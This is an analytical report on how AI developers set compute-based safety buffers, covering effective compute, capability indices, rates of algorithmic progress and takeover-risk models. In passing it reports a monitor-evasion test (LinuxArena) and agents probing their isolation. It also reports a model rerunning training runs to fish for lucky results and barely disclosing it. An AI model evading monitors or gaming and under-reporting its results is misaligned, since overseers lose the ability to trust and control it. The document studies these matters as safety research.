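Reinforcement learning widens the gap between effective compute and ability. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, which is also what test loss measures. Reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks, such as fixing a program. This can make the model much better at hacking while its loss on ordinary text stays the same or gets slightly worse. The developer knows how many operations the extra training used, but the pre-training curve doesn't cover them, so adding them to the total doesn't reliably show how much the model improved.

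Computation at run time is a separate problem because the user decides how much to use. The coding system AlphaCode, one of the cases that Davidson and colleagues examined, generated large numbers of programs and chose which to submit. A small version that generated a million programs beat a version with about 100 times its training compute that generated a thousand. A model like this has no single level of effective compute, so the developer has to state how many attempts, or how much reasoning, any figure is based on. An attacker with more money may get more out of the model than the testers did.

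Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, gives some recent examples. One test, CoBench, gives a model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the earlier Claude Opus 5, although staff thought it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it tended to run shorter investigations on the same budget. Anthropic doubted that this affected the score much, but even a small effect could reverse the order of two models with close scores.

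More reasoning doesn't always bring out more of a dangerous ability. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring system noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22 percent of the time with extended reasoning switched off and 13.9 percent with it on. Testers who assumed extended reasoning would give the worst case would have understated the risk. They have to try several settings, because the one that gives the worst case can differ from one danger to the next.

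### From effective compute to a capability index

By 2026 Anthropic was tracking its models' progress with a capability index, which it reported in system cards, the reports a developer publishes with new models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the index first appeared in that card in April. The Opus 5 card also has a section on it, and Anthropic used it again in the Mythos 5.1 card in September. That card's section on automated AI research gives an index score and a trend line but no multiple of effective compute.

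Anthropic adapted the index from one that Epoch AI built. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing people who have sat different exams. Each model gets a number for its ability, and each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty and another for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. In the usual form of the method,

**predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))**

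where A is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s its sharpness. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If s is 0.1, a model ten points higher should score 73 percent. A computer adjusts all the numbers together until the predictions fit the known results as closely as possible.

The method can place an old model tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one tested only on hard benchmarks on the same scale, provided that results from other models link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. *Epoch AI*, another page of the notes, says Anthropic's data include about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link Epoch's collection to Anthropic's benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

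An index of this kind fixes one serious fault in effective compute. Its benchmarks test the finished model, so it counts gains from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and better tools. But the score has no natural unit. Anthropic sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and a reader cannot tell from the index how much compute separates 130 from 140.

A developer could convert points into compute by plotting the index against training compute for a baseline family, which is the four-step procedure with a different test. The result would be imprecise. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 158.20 to 169.00. If tenfold more compute added ten points, a figure chosen only for illustration, that interval would span a factor of 12 in compute, which is wider than a 6x buffer.

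The intervals probably exaggerate the uncertainty about which of two models is better. Anthropic calculates them by fitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. A selection that raises one recent model's score may also raise those of models with similar scores. Even so, Mythos 5.1 was only 1.25 points above Opus 5 and 2.5 above Mythos 5.

Anthropic also refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which slightly changes earlier scores. The changes have stayed well within the error bars, but a company that set an alert threshold at 165 would have to decide whether to adjust it when scores change.

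Like any average, the index can hide a large gain in one area, and a difference of 1.25 points does not show where a model improved. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release on a contest to train a small language model quickly under a tight budget, and found it markedly better than Opus 5. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for such tasks. On two tests that required more judgement, Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level.

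### One index, several readings

Conclusions from the index also depend on how people analyse it. Anthropic compares the slope of its progress before and after a chosen date to see whether progress has sped up. For Mythos Preview, the ratio of the two slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the date, according to *Section 2* of the same notes.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that lifted the trend line without making it steeper. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated instead that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when the analysis included other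 companies' models.

Only a few models have come out since the jump, so their scores can fit either a one-time rise or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Scores from later models will be needed to tell which it was. Outsiders can do little to settle the question sooner, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

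A score also does not lead to action unless the developer has said which score would matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, agrees that the newest model had not crossed the next biological threshold but asks what higher score would have counted as crossing it. CoBench is better in this respect because Anthropic has said that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85 percent on it, so readers can see how far a model is from that score.

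### Scheduling tests with a rough measure

Defenders of effective compute can accept most of these faults and still use it to decide when to test. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a 4x increase only triggered a fuller assessment and did not determine whether a model was dangerous or safe. Overestimating the increase wastes some of the testers' time, and underestimating it delays the test.

How much delay a developer can tolerate depends on the gap between the testing interval and the buffer. If the developer tests at every 4x increase in effective compute and the true buffer is 6x, the model reaches the capability threshold before the test when the estimate is too low by a factor of more than 1.5. In the loss example, that is an error of 2 percent of the reducible loss. With a test at every 2x, the estimate can be too low by a factor of three, or 5.3 percent of the reducible loss. More frequent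 testing can therefore make up for a poor measurement, though testers still need part of the gap to finish their work.

A developer can often do without the loss curve. Suppose its last fully tested model used 10^25 operations, and it is about to start a 90-day run of 10^26. Small experiments suggest that the new algorithms are between 1.5 and 3 times as efficient. The new model would then reach 4x the effective compute of the last one on day 12 at the higher figure, or day 24 at the lower. If the developer tests on day 12, the model will be between 2x and 4x ahead, so the test comes in time even though the efficiency estimate may be off by a factor of two.

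Scheduling evaluations is easier than setting a buffer because it only requires comparing a new model with one the developer already has. The two models usually share a test set and much of their design, so many of the measurement errors affect both and cancel out. To say that a model is 6x short of danger, the developer also has to know how much effective compute would make it dangerous, and no one has observed that point. In 2024 Anthropic kept its 4x trigger and gave up its 6x buffer, which fits this distinction.

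The defence does not cover gains from post-training, which never set off a trigger based on pre-training. Since a company knows the size of a reinforcement learning run in advance, it could test the model before and after every large one, using the best tools and prompts available. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements in any case, and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better technique.

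## How many months a given multiple of compute lasts

On current estimates, a 6x buffer lasts about four to eight months. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress, with estimates running from less than 2x to 60x a year. Researchers agree fairly closely on how fast training compute is growing.

Anthropic's historical figure of 35x a year was the combined effect of growth in computation, algorithmic progress and post-training enhancements. There are newer estimates for computation and algorithms, and some of the estimates for algorithms already include part of the post-training gains.

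### Growth in training compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, dated 5 November 2026, gives the same rate for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x. Anthropic's calculation uses 4.2x, which matches an Epoch AI estimate that starts in 2018, so the difference from 5x may come mostly from the choice of years and models.

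Epoch AI's figures allow a rough split of the 5x:

- Better hardware contributes about 1.5x. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023.
- Longer training runs contribute about 1.4x.
- More spending contributes about 2.5x. The cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5x a year, but part of that pays for the longer runs.

These multiply to about 5.2x, although they cover different periods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar account of the past decade, with 1.5x a year from hardware and 2.5x from investment, for a total of about 4x.

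Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. A company that starts a run is stuck with the chips and methods it started with, so beyond a certain length it would do better to start later with newer ones and train for less time. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6x a year, unless companies made up the difference by using more chips at once.

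Chip supply may also slow growth. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, after about 6x in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total has grown, but within a few years they may hold a much larger share of that total. Their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes.

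Neither limit alone would change a buffer's length much. If compute growth fell from 5x to 2.5x a year while algorithms kept improving 9x a year, a 6x buffer would last 6.9 months instead of 5.6.

### The older estimate of 3x for algorithms

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind Anthropic's 2.8x. It compared hundreds of models and estimated that training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In the 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the study's lead author, Anson Ho, gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5x to 64x for the yearly efficiency gain. This interval is based on updated data and is much wider than the original one.

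Ho also points out that the study assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Several other figures also fall near 3x or 4x, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, argues that this agreement is misleading. Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x concerns the compute needed to train a model, while another estimate of about 3x concerns the compute needed to run one. Reducing the compute needed to run a model doesn't bring a developer's next model closer to a capability threshold, but it does let an attacker make more attempts with the current model.

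Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools one estimate of running efficiency with three of training efficiency and gets about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Pooling them suits a paper about how much research AI models could do on a fixed stock of chips, but only the training estimates are relevant to a safety buffer.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide better support for the old rate in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of training compute from the effects of the developer and the release date. Methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.4x a year. This estimate excludes any lasting advantage one company has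 over the others.

### The Rosetta Stone estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found faster progress. Because most benchmarks saturate within a year or two, the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, using the method that Epoch AI now uses for its capability index. They built the scale without dates or compute so they could study how capability relates to each.

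The estimate starts with three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training method and differ mainly in compute, so comparing their scores shows how much capability rises with compute. The slope, k, is the number of units capability rises each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Ho and colleagues then subtracted the effect of compute from the scores of frontier models released over several years. They attributed the remainder to better algorithms and data, and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year. To express this as compute, they worked out how much extra compute would have bought the same rise:

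**annual algorithmic gain = e^(0.297 / k)**

With the average slope of 0.168, the gain is about 6x a year.

They repeated the calculation for the models that got the most out of their compute at any given time, whether or not those models were the most capable, and got about 9x a year. The table shows how much both figures depend on which family the slope comes from, with intervals in brackets.

| Family used for the slope | Slope (k) | Most capable models | Most efficient models |
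|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x (2x to 10x) | 8x (6x to 10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x (1x to 10x) | 4x (3x to 6x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x (7x to 50x) | 30x (20x to 40x) |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6x (1x to 50x) | 9x (3x to 40x) |

The Llama 3.1 models account for most of the spread. Extra compute seemed to help them less, so including them increases the share of the industry's progress attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and are suspicious of it, but they had no strong reason to exclude the models.

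When Ho and colleagues included distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, the estimate fell from 6x to about 5x, and estimates for individual families ranged from 3x to 20x. An ordinary regression gave 20x, with an interval of 7x to 40x. A direct search for models that reached the same capability with less compute gave about 10x, with results ranging from 2x to 400x.

For a frontier developer's own buffer, 6x is probably a better central figure than 9x, because the 9x also reflects small, efficient models that may be far from any capability threshold. The 9x is more useful for estimating how soon a company with less compute could reach the threshold.

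The paper's numbers also give total growth directly, without multiplying separate estimates. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. At the average slope, this means effective compute grew about 26x a year, so a 6x buffer lasts 6.6 months. The buffer lasts 7.8 months with the Llama 2 slope, which gives 16x growth a year, and 4.7 months with the Llama 3.1 slope, which gives 98x.

The scores come from finished models, so they include some post-training gains. Multiplying these estimates by Anthropic's informal 3x for post-training would count those gains twice. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, so it is more reasonable to multiply its 3x by Anthropic's guess, which also gives 9x.

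Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter is about 10x a year, counting all training, including post-training. The 80 percent interval is 2x to 50x. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x.

### What produced the gains

A past rate predicts the next six months well only if its causes still apply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates those causes by recreating old training methods.

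The researchers replaced components of a small modern transformer, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), with older equivalents one at a time. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same test loss. Most single improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. All of them together, including the move from the older LSTM design, reduced it by 7.9x in these small models. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x.

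They next trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, to see whether the efficiency gap between the two designs changed with compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. A transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 scaled about as well as a modern one, so those improvements seem to help by roughly the same factor at every size.

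The researchers extended these curves to the compute levels of 2023, where the move from LSTMs to transformers was worth 352x, a better balance between model size and training data 3.7x, and the other improvements 2.6x. The total is about 3,360x since 2012 (2.1x a year), well below the 22,000x in the 2024 study. At very small amounts of compute, the gain over the same years might have been only 20x. Much of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas may therefore have come from companies putting more compute into the first two of these improvements.

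The measured rate also depends on the baseline. The paper considers a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model at a time. Their algorithmic advantage over LSTMs grows 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x.

A developer can misjudge how long its buffer will last if it takes the buffer from one comparison and the growth rate from another. The paper assumes that computation grows 4.1x a year, so total growth is 6.7x a year against LSTMs and 4.1x against ordinary transformers. If the developer measured a 6x buffer against LSTMs but used the growth rate for transformers, it would expect the buffer to last 15 months when it would last only 11.

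Ho's main objection is that the paper extrapolates a long way. Its largest LSTM experiments used roughly 100,000 times less compute than the models of 2023. The researchers also ran no experiments on training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data by training small models with different combinations of published training methods and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a gain of 12x over the period, and better methods gave 3.7x. Together they gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x in six years, which is less than the 44x that comes from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han think their models were too small to show some of the gains that larger ones get, and they did not test synthetic data.

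Separate improvements overlapped in both sets of experiments. Anthropic calculated its 35x figure by multiplying algorithmic and post-training gains as if they were independent, so it may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

### If compute growth slows

If algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would reduce both factors in G. Going by the LSTM comparison, if compute grew 2x a year instead of 4.1x, the algorithmic advantage would grow about 1.27x a year instead of 1.63x. Total growth would fall from 6.7x to 2.5x a year, and a 6x buffer would last 23 months instead of 11. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, the buffer would last 18 months.

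A surge in compute would make a given multiple last fewer months. It could also produce surprises, because a method that works well only at large scale may look unimpressive in small experiments. A developer that schedules its tests based on such experiments could underestimate how quickly a large run will use up the buffer.

Recent experience fits this account less well. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a likelier explanation. Patel and Han add that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which neither set of experiments covered. A shortage of chips therefore may not lengthen a developer's buffer.

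### Why a thirteenfold range only halves the time

The table combines 5x growth in training compute with four of the algorithmic estimates.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Total growth per year (G) | How long a 6x buffer lasts | What six months equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 7.9 months | 3.9x |
| 6x | 30x | 6.3 months | 5.5x |
| 9x | 45x | 5.6 months | 6.7x |
| 40x | 200x | 4.1 months | 14x |

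G rises about thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom row, but the buffer still lasts roughly half as long. The pace would have to double to halve the time, and doubling the pace squares G. Squaring 15x gives 225x, slightly more than the 200x in the bottom row.

Uncertainty about compute growth matters even less. If algorithms improve 9x a year, raising compute growth from 4x to 6x a year shortens the buffer from 6.0 months to 5.4.

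A better estimate of G would not help a security programme that takes nine months, because a 6x buffer runs out sooner than that in every row. For a safeguard that takes six months, whether the buffer is long enough depends on G. G also affects how much time testers have. In the worst case, with only 1.5x of the buffer left, they have about eight weeks at the slow end of the range and four at the fast end, which is no more than the month Anthropic allowed for a round of tests.

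Converting months into compute is less precise than the reverse, because the error compounds over the period. Nine months could equal 7.6x to 53x compute. Twenty months, the time Anthropic took to put ASL-3 in place, could equal about 90x to 6,800x. A developer that promises a long buffer in months therefore can't say with any confidence how weak a model should set off the alarm.

These rates are all averages, and the pace has changed before. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. At their average slope, a 6x buffer would have lasted about 10 months before the change and 5 after it. Their evidence for the change is not conclusive, because the same method detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

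Epoch AI's capability index supports the same conclusion. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A long-run average will be slow to show the next change in pace, whether it comes from AI that does AI research or something else.

### One company's pace

A buffer belongs to one developer, whose pace can differ from the industry's. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. If both companies spend a constant share on training and their chips improve at the average rate, this difference changes the length of a 6x buffer by less than two weeks.

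Differences in method can be much larger. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient with compute as others. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date.

Some of that variation probably reflects specialisation or fine-tuning. It also matters less for the strongest models, where training compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Still, a company that switched from one of its less efficient methods to one of its best could use up a 6x buffer without using more compute.

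A single company's compute also grows unevenly. The news site Transformer reports that earlier GPT releases were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before, while GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. At the industry's average of 5x a year, a 100x increase takes almost three years. Anyone who applied that average to OpenAI would have misjudged both the earlier releases and GPT-5. OpenAI knew the size of each run in advance. A developer needs an annual average only for runs it hasn't planned.

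## Whether safeguard work speeds up when AI progress does

Faster AI progress makes a compute buffer run out sooner, but this does no harm if safeguard work speeds up equally. If safeguard work lags behind, less of it gets done before the same 6x compute buffer runs out. The evidence on how much AI speeds up capability research is much better than the evidence on how much it speeds up safeguard work.

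### A six-month safeguard when progress doubles

Suppose a buffer lasts exactly six months at the old pace, and the safeguard it has to cover takes six months to build. Let p be the factor by which AI progress speeds up and s the factor by which safeguard work speeds up. Then

**time available = 6 / p months**

**time needed = 6 / s months**

The table shows what happens when progress doubles (p = 2), starting from growth of 35x a year. At that starting rate, the original six-month buffer is 5.9x.

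| Speedup of safeguard work (s) | Time needed | Time available | Shortfall | Buffer that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 35x |
| 1.5x | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 11x |
| 2x | 3 months | 3 months | None | 5.9x |

The last column is the old buffer raised to the power p / s, so the multiple a developer needs depends only on the ratio of the two speedups. If progress and safeguard work both became ten times as fast, 5.9x would still be enough.

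A buffer fixed at six months can instead be too large. In the bottom row, it would put the alert threshold 35x below the danger level, when the safeguard work needs a buffer of only 5.9x.

### Thresholds defined by pace

A developer can also treat a large rise in p as a danger in itself, as Anthropic did in 2024 with its threshold of about 1,000x in a year. How large a speedup such a threshold represents depends on the baseline. Growth of 81x in a year is double the pace of progress if the baseline is 9x, the example in Anthropic's 2026 policy, but only a 24 percent speedup if the baseline is 35x.

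In his post on the 2024 policy, one of Stein-Perlman's two criticisms of the 1,000x figure was that a company that waits to observe 1,000x growth detects the change late. At that rate, a 6x buffer lasts about three months, so a year of observation would take almost four times as long as the buffer lasts.

He also pointed out that progress from sources other than computation would have to become about 2.7 times as fast. AI research assistants can improve algorithms and post-training quickly, but they can't increase chip factories' output at short notice. If training computation keeps growing 4.2x a year, all of the acceleration has to come from better algorithms and post-training, which normally contribute 8.4x a year (2.8 × 3). Doubling the overall pace to 1,225x a year would require 292x from them, which is 8.4 to the power of 2.7.

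A serious acceleration could therefore stay below the 1,000x threshold. If AI doubled the pace of everything except computation, effective compute would grow about 296x a year, and a 6x buffer would last less than four months instead of six.

Measuring over a shorter period would give an earlier warning. Three months at 1,000x a year brings 5.6x growth, compared with 2.4x at the historical pace. But a single unusually good model can also produce a jump without any lasting change in pace, which is how Anthropic explained Claude Mythos Preview. To detect a speedup before it shows up in the growth rate, a developer has to look at what its models contribute to research.

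### How much AI speeds up capability research

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speedup, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, and they now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

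Controlled experiments show which parts of research AI has sped up. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. Its eight open-ended tasks were in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and the same separate AI agent always wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

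Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computation to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3x, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15x to 4.37x. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

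The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. Relative to the expert's final score, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, without accelerating. Recent models mostly reach an expert's result with less computation, which is a different skill from finding a much better result.

Novelty is harder to judge from these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by other models, and none contained a component new to the literature. But none of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may give little opportunity or reason to invent anything.

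*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test of invention, in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to develop a new post-training method. The target was the improvement from a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

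A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers human researchers went on to write. The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions a field was pursuing but worse at turning them into the specific approaches people used.

These results are compatible with a doubled pace. If AI does most of the programming and runs better experiments, a company can move much faster while people still supply the important ideas. For a safety buffer, it doesn't matter whether AI or people had the ideas. Epoch AI also tried only one invention task, and two newer models that already knew the human method came closer to matching it.

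### Whether AI can do safety research

AI should help most with safeguards that a computer can score, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. Staff can measure how many known attacks the classifier stops and how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake. A computer can also partly score how well models are isolated from the internet, because AI agents can search for ways out, as OpenAI's did in September 2026.

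Other safety work has no such score, because nobody can check directly whether a method for aligning today's models will work on a much more capable one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Dangerous capabilities could therefore pull further ahead of safeguards, since hacking is easier to score than a model's trustworthiness.

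On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress, so models had to decide for themselves what a good result was. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had also worked with the score, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

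Both models lost a similar proportion, so there is no sign that unscored research improves more slowly. If the multiplier doubles every three months in both settings, halving it puts unscored research about three months behind. Safeguard work that followed this pattern would stay about three months behind capability research instead of falling further behind, but that lag would still take up half of a six-month buffer.

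The most direct evidence on safety research comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which experienced researchers chose the better of two proposals for AI safety projects. On 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the others 77 percent of the time. Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. More reasoning helped, since the same model scored 48 percent at its lowest reasoning setting.

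In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had discussed and revised their scores, while the models had no chance to. The commenter also asked whether human agreement was better than random only after the discussion. Someone replied, conceding both points but defending varying a model's reasoning effort as the more principled way to test it. The objection weakens the claim that people are better judges than models. It also suggests that safety research may be slow because experts who start out disagreeing about which projects are worthwhile can't give an AI system clear examples to learn from.

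Opinions differ on how much AI will speed up safeguard work. Shah and colleagues rely on AI to do much of the mitigation work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that people are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI accelerating the research. The two views partly concern different tasks. A company can estimate how long it takes to isolate a computer network, and AI may shorten that time. But nobody knows how long an unsolved research problem will take, so nobody can say how large a buffer it needs, whatever the value of s.

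### Steps that take the same time anyway

Even when AI does part of a job very quickly, the slowest steps limit how soon the whole job is finished. Recruitment, hardware deliveries, construction, outside reviews and studies with human volunteers may take as long as before.

Suppose such steps take up two months of a six-month programme, and AI doubles the speed of the other four months' work. The programme then takes four months, an overall speedup of 1.5x, and needs the 11x buffer in the middle row of the table. For the programme to finish in three months, AI would have to make the other work four times as fast. If the fixed steps took three months, AI could not reduce the total below three months.

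A buffer for this programme has to combine both units. The work that speeds up with AI progress needs a constant multiple of compute, and the fixed steps need a constant number of months. A developer can reduce the months needed by doing the fixed steps before any alert.

Checking AI's work may become another slow step. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all such research carefully. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a milder version of the problem. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the best human experts measured the random variation first and ignored any gain smaller than it.

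This hurts safeguard work more than capability research. Researchers usually learn that a training method doesn't work when the next model performs worse than they expected, but they may not learn that a safeguard doesn't work until an attacker or a misaligned model gets past it.

### Gan's model of capability and safety knowledge

Economist Li Gan treats safety progress and capability progress as separate processes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The model follows one AI lab from the point where AI can fully automate software engineering to the point where it surpasses top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. The lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

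Capability advances at a pace of

**φ × √(research compute)**

where φ is the research productivity of the lab's current model. Productivity rises tenfold over the period, because stronger models do research faster. The lab's total compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold in 18 months and its square root rises by a factor of 2.8. By the end, capability is therefore advancing about 28 times as fast as at the start.

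Safety knowledge builds up at a rate of

**0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)) per month**

The first half of the bracket represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what the lab learns from studying models already in use. The second half rises with the share of compute that goes to safety, but with diminishing returns. When that share is the normal 5 percent, the bracket equals one, and each month of work lowers all later danger by about 8 percent.

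In this baseline, safety knowledge does not build up faster as models improve or as total compute grows. This is close to the top row of the table, where s stays at 1 while p keeps rising. Giving safety a larger share of the lab's compute speeds up learning, but less than proportionally. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent makes learning about a fifth faster, and making it twice as fast as at 5 percent takes a 45 percent share.

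Some of the risk of permanently losing human control over AI builds up with each month the lab spends at a given capability level, and some comes with each step to a higher level. Safety knowledge reduces both. Slowing research therefore gives that knowledge more time to grow before the lab reaches each level, but it also exposes the lab to the risk at that level for longer.

Halving the share of compute for capability research gives safety knowledge another 4.1 months to build up. That lowers danger at the final level by about 30 percent, even if safety research gets no extra compute, though longer exposure cancels part of that gain. If safety research also received the 25 percentage points of compute taken from capability research, safety knowledge would grow about 1.7 times as fast.

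Gan also compares taking compute from capability research with taking it from customers. Near the best fixed allocation that takes compute from customers, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than one taken from customers, but it delays the better models that customers are waiting for. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the lab uses more of the safety compute early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point for the same loss of services. Taking compute from capability research would reduce services less for the same safety benefit if customers couldn't use most of the compute that finishing the period would free.

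The percentages follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. The assumption about safety knowledge also affects when a lab should slow down. Gan finds that a lab should do more of its safety work early, unless safety research becomes more productive quickly enough. If stronger models made safety researchers much faster, a month late in the period would be worth far more than a month at the start.

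### The AI Futures Project's proposal

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from *How to pace the US frontier* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In their worked example, a limit on risk reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to set how fast safety knowledge grows.

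Lifland and colleagues suggest four measures, beginning with a temporary pause because it needs the least preparation. The government could then set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise if the system worked. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute, so auditors would not need to decide whether each project was really about safety. Lifland and colleagues still assume that this research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute directly on capability research.

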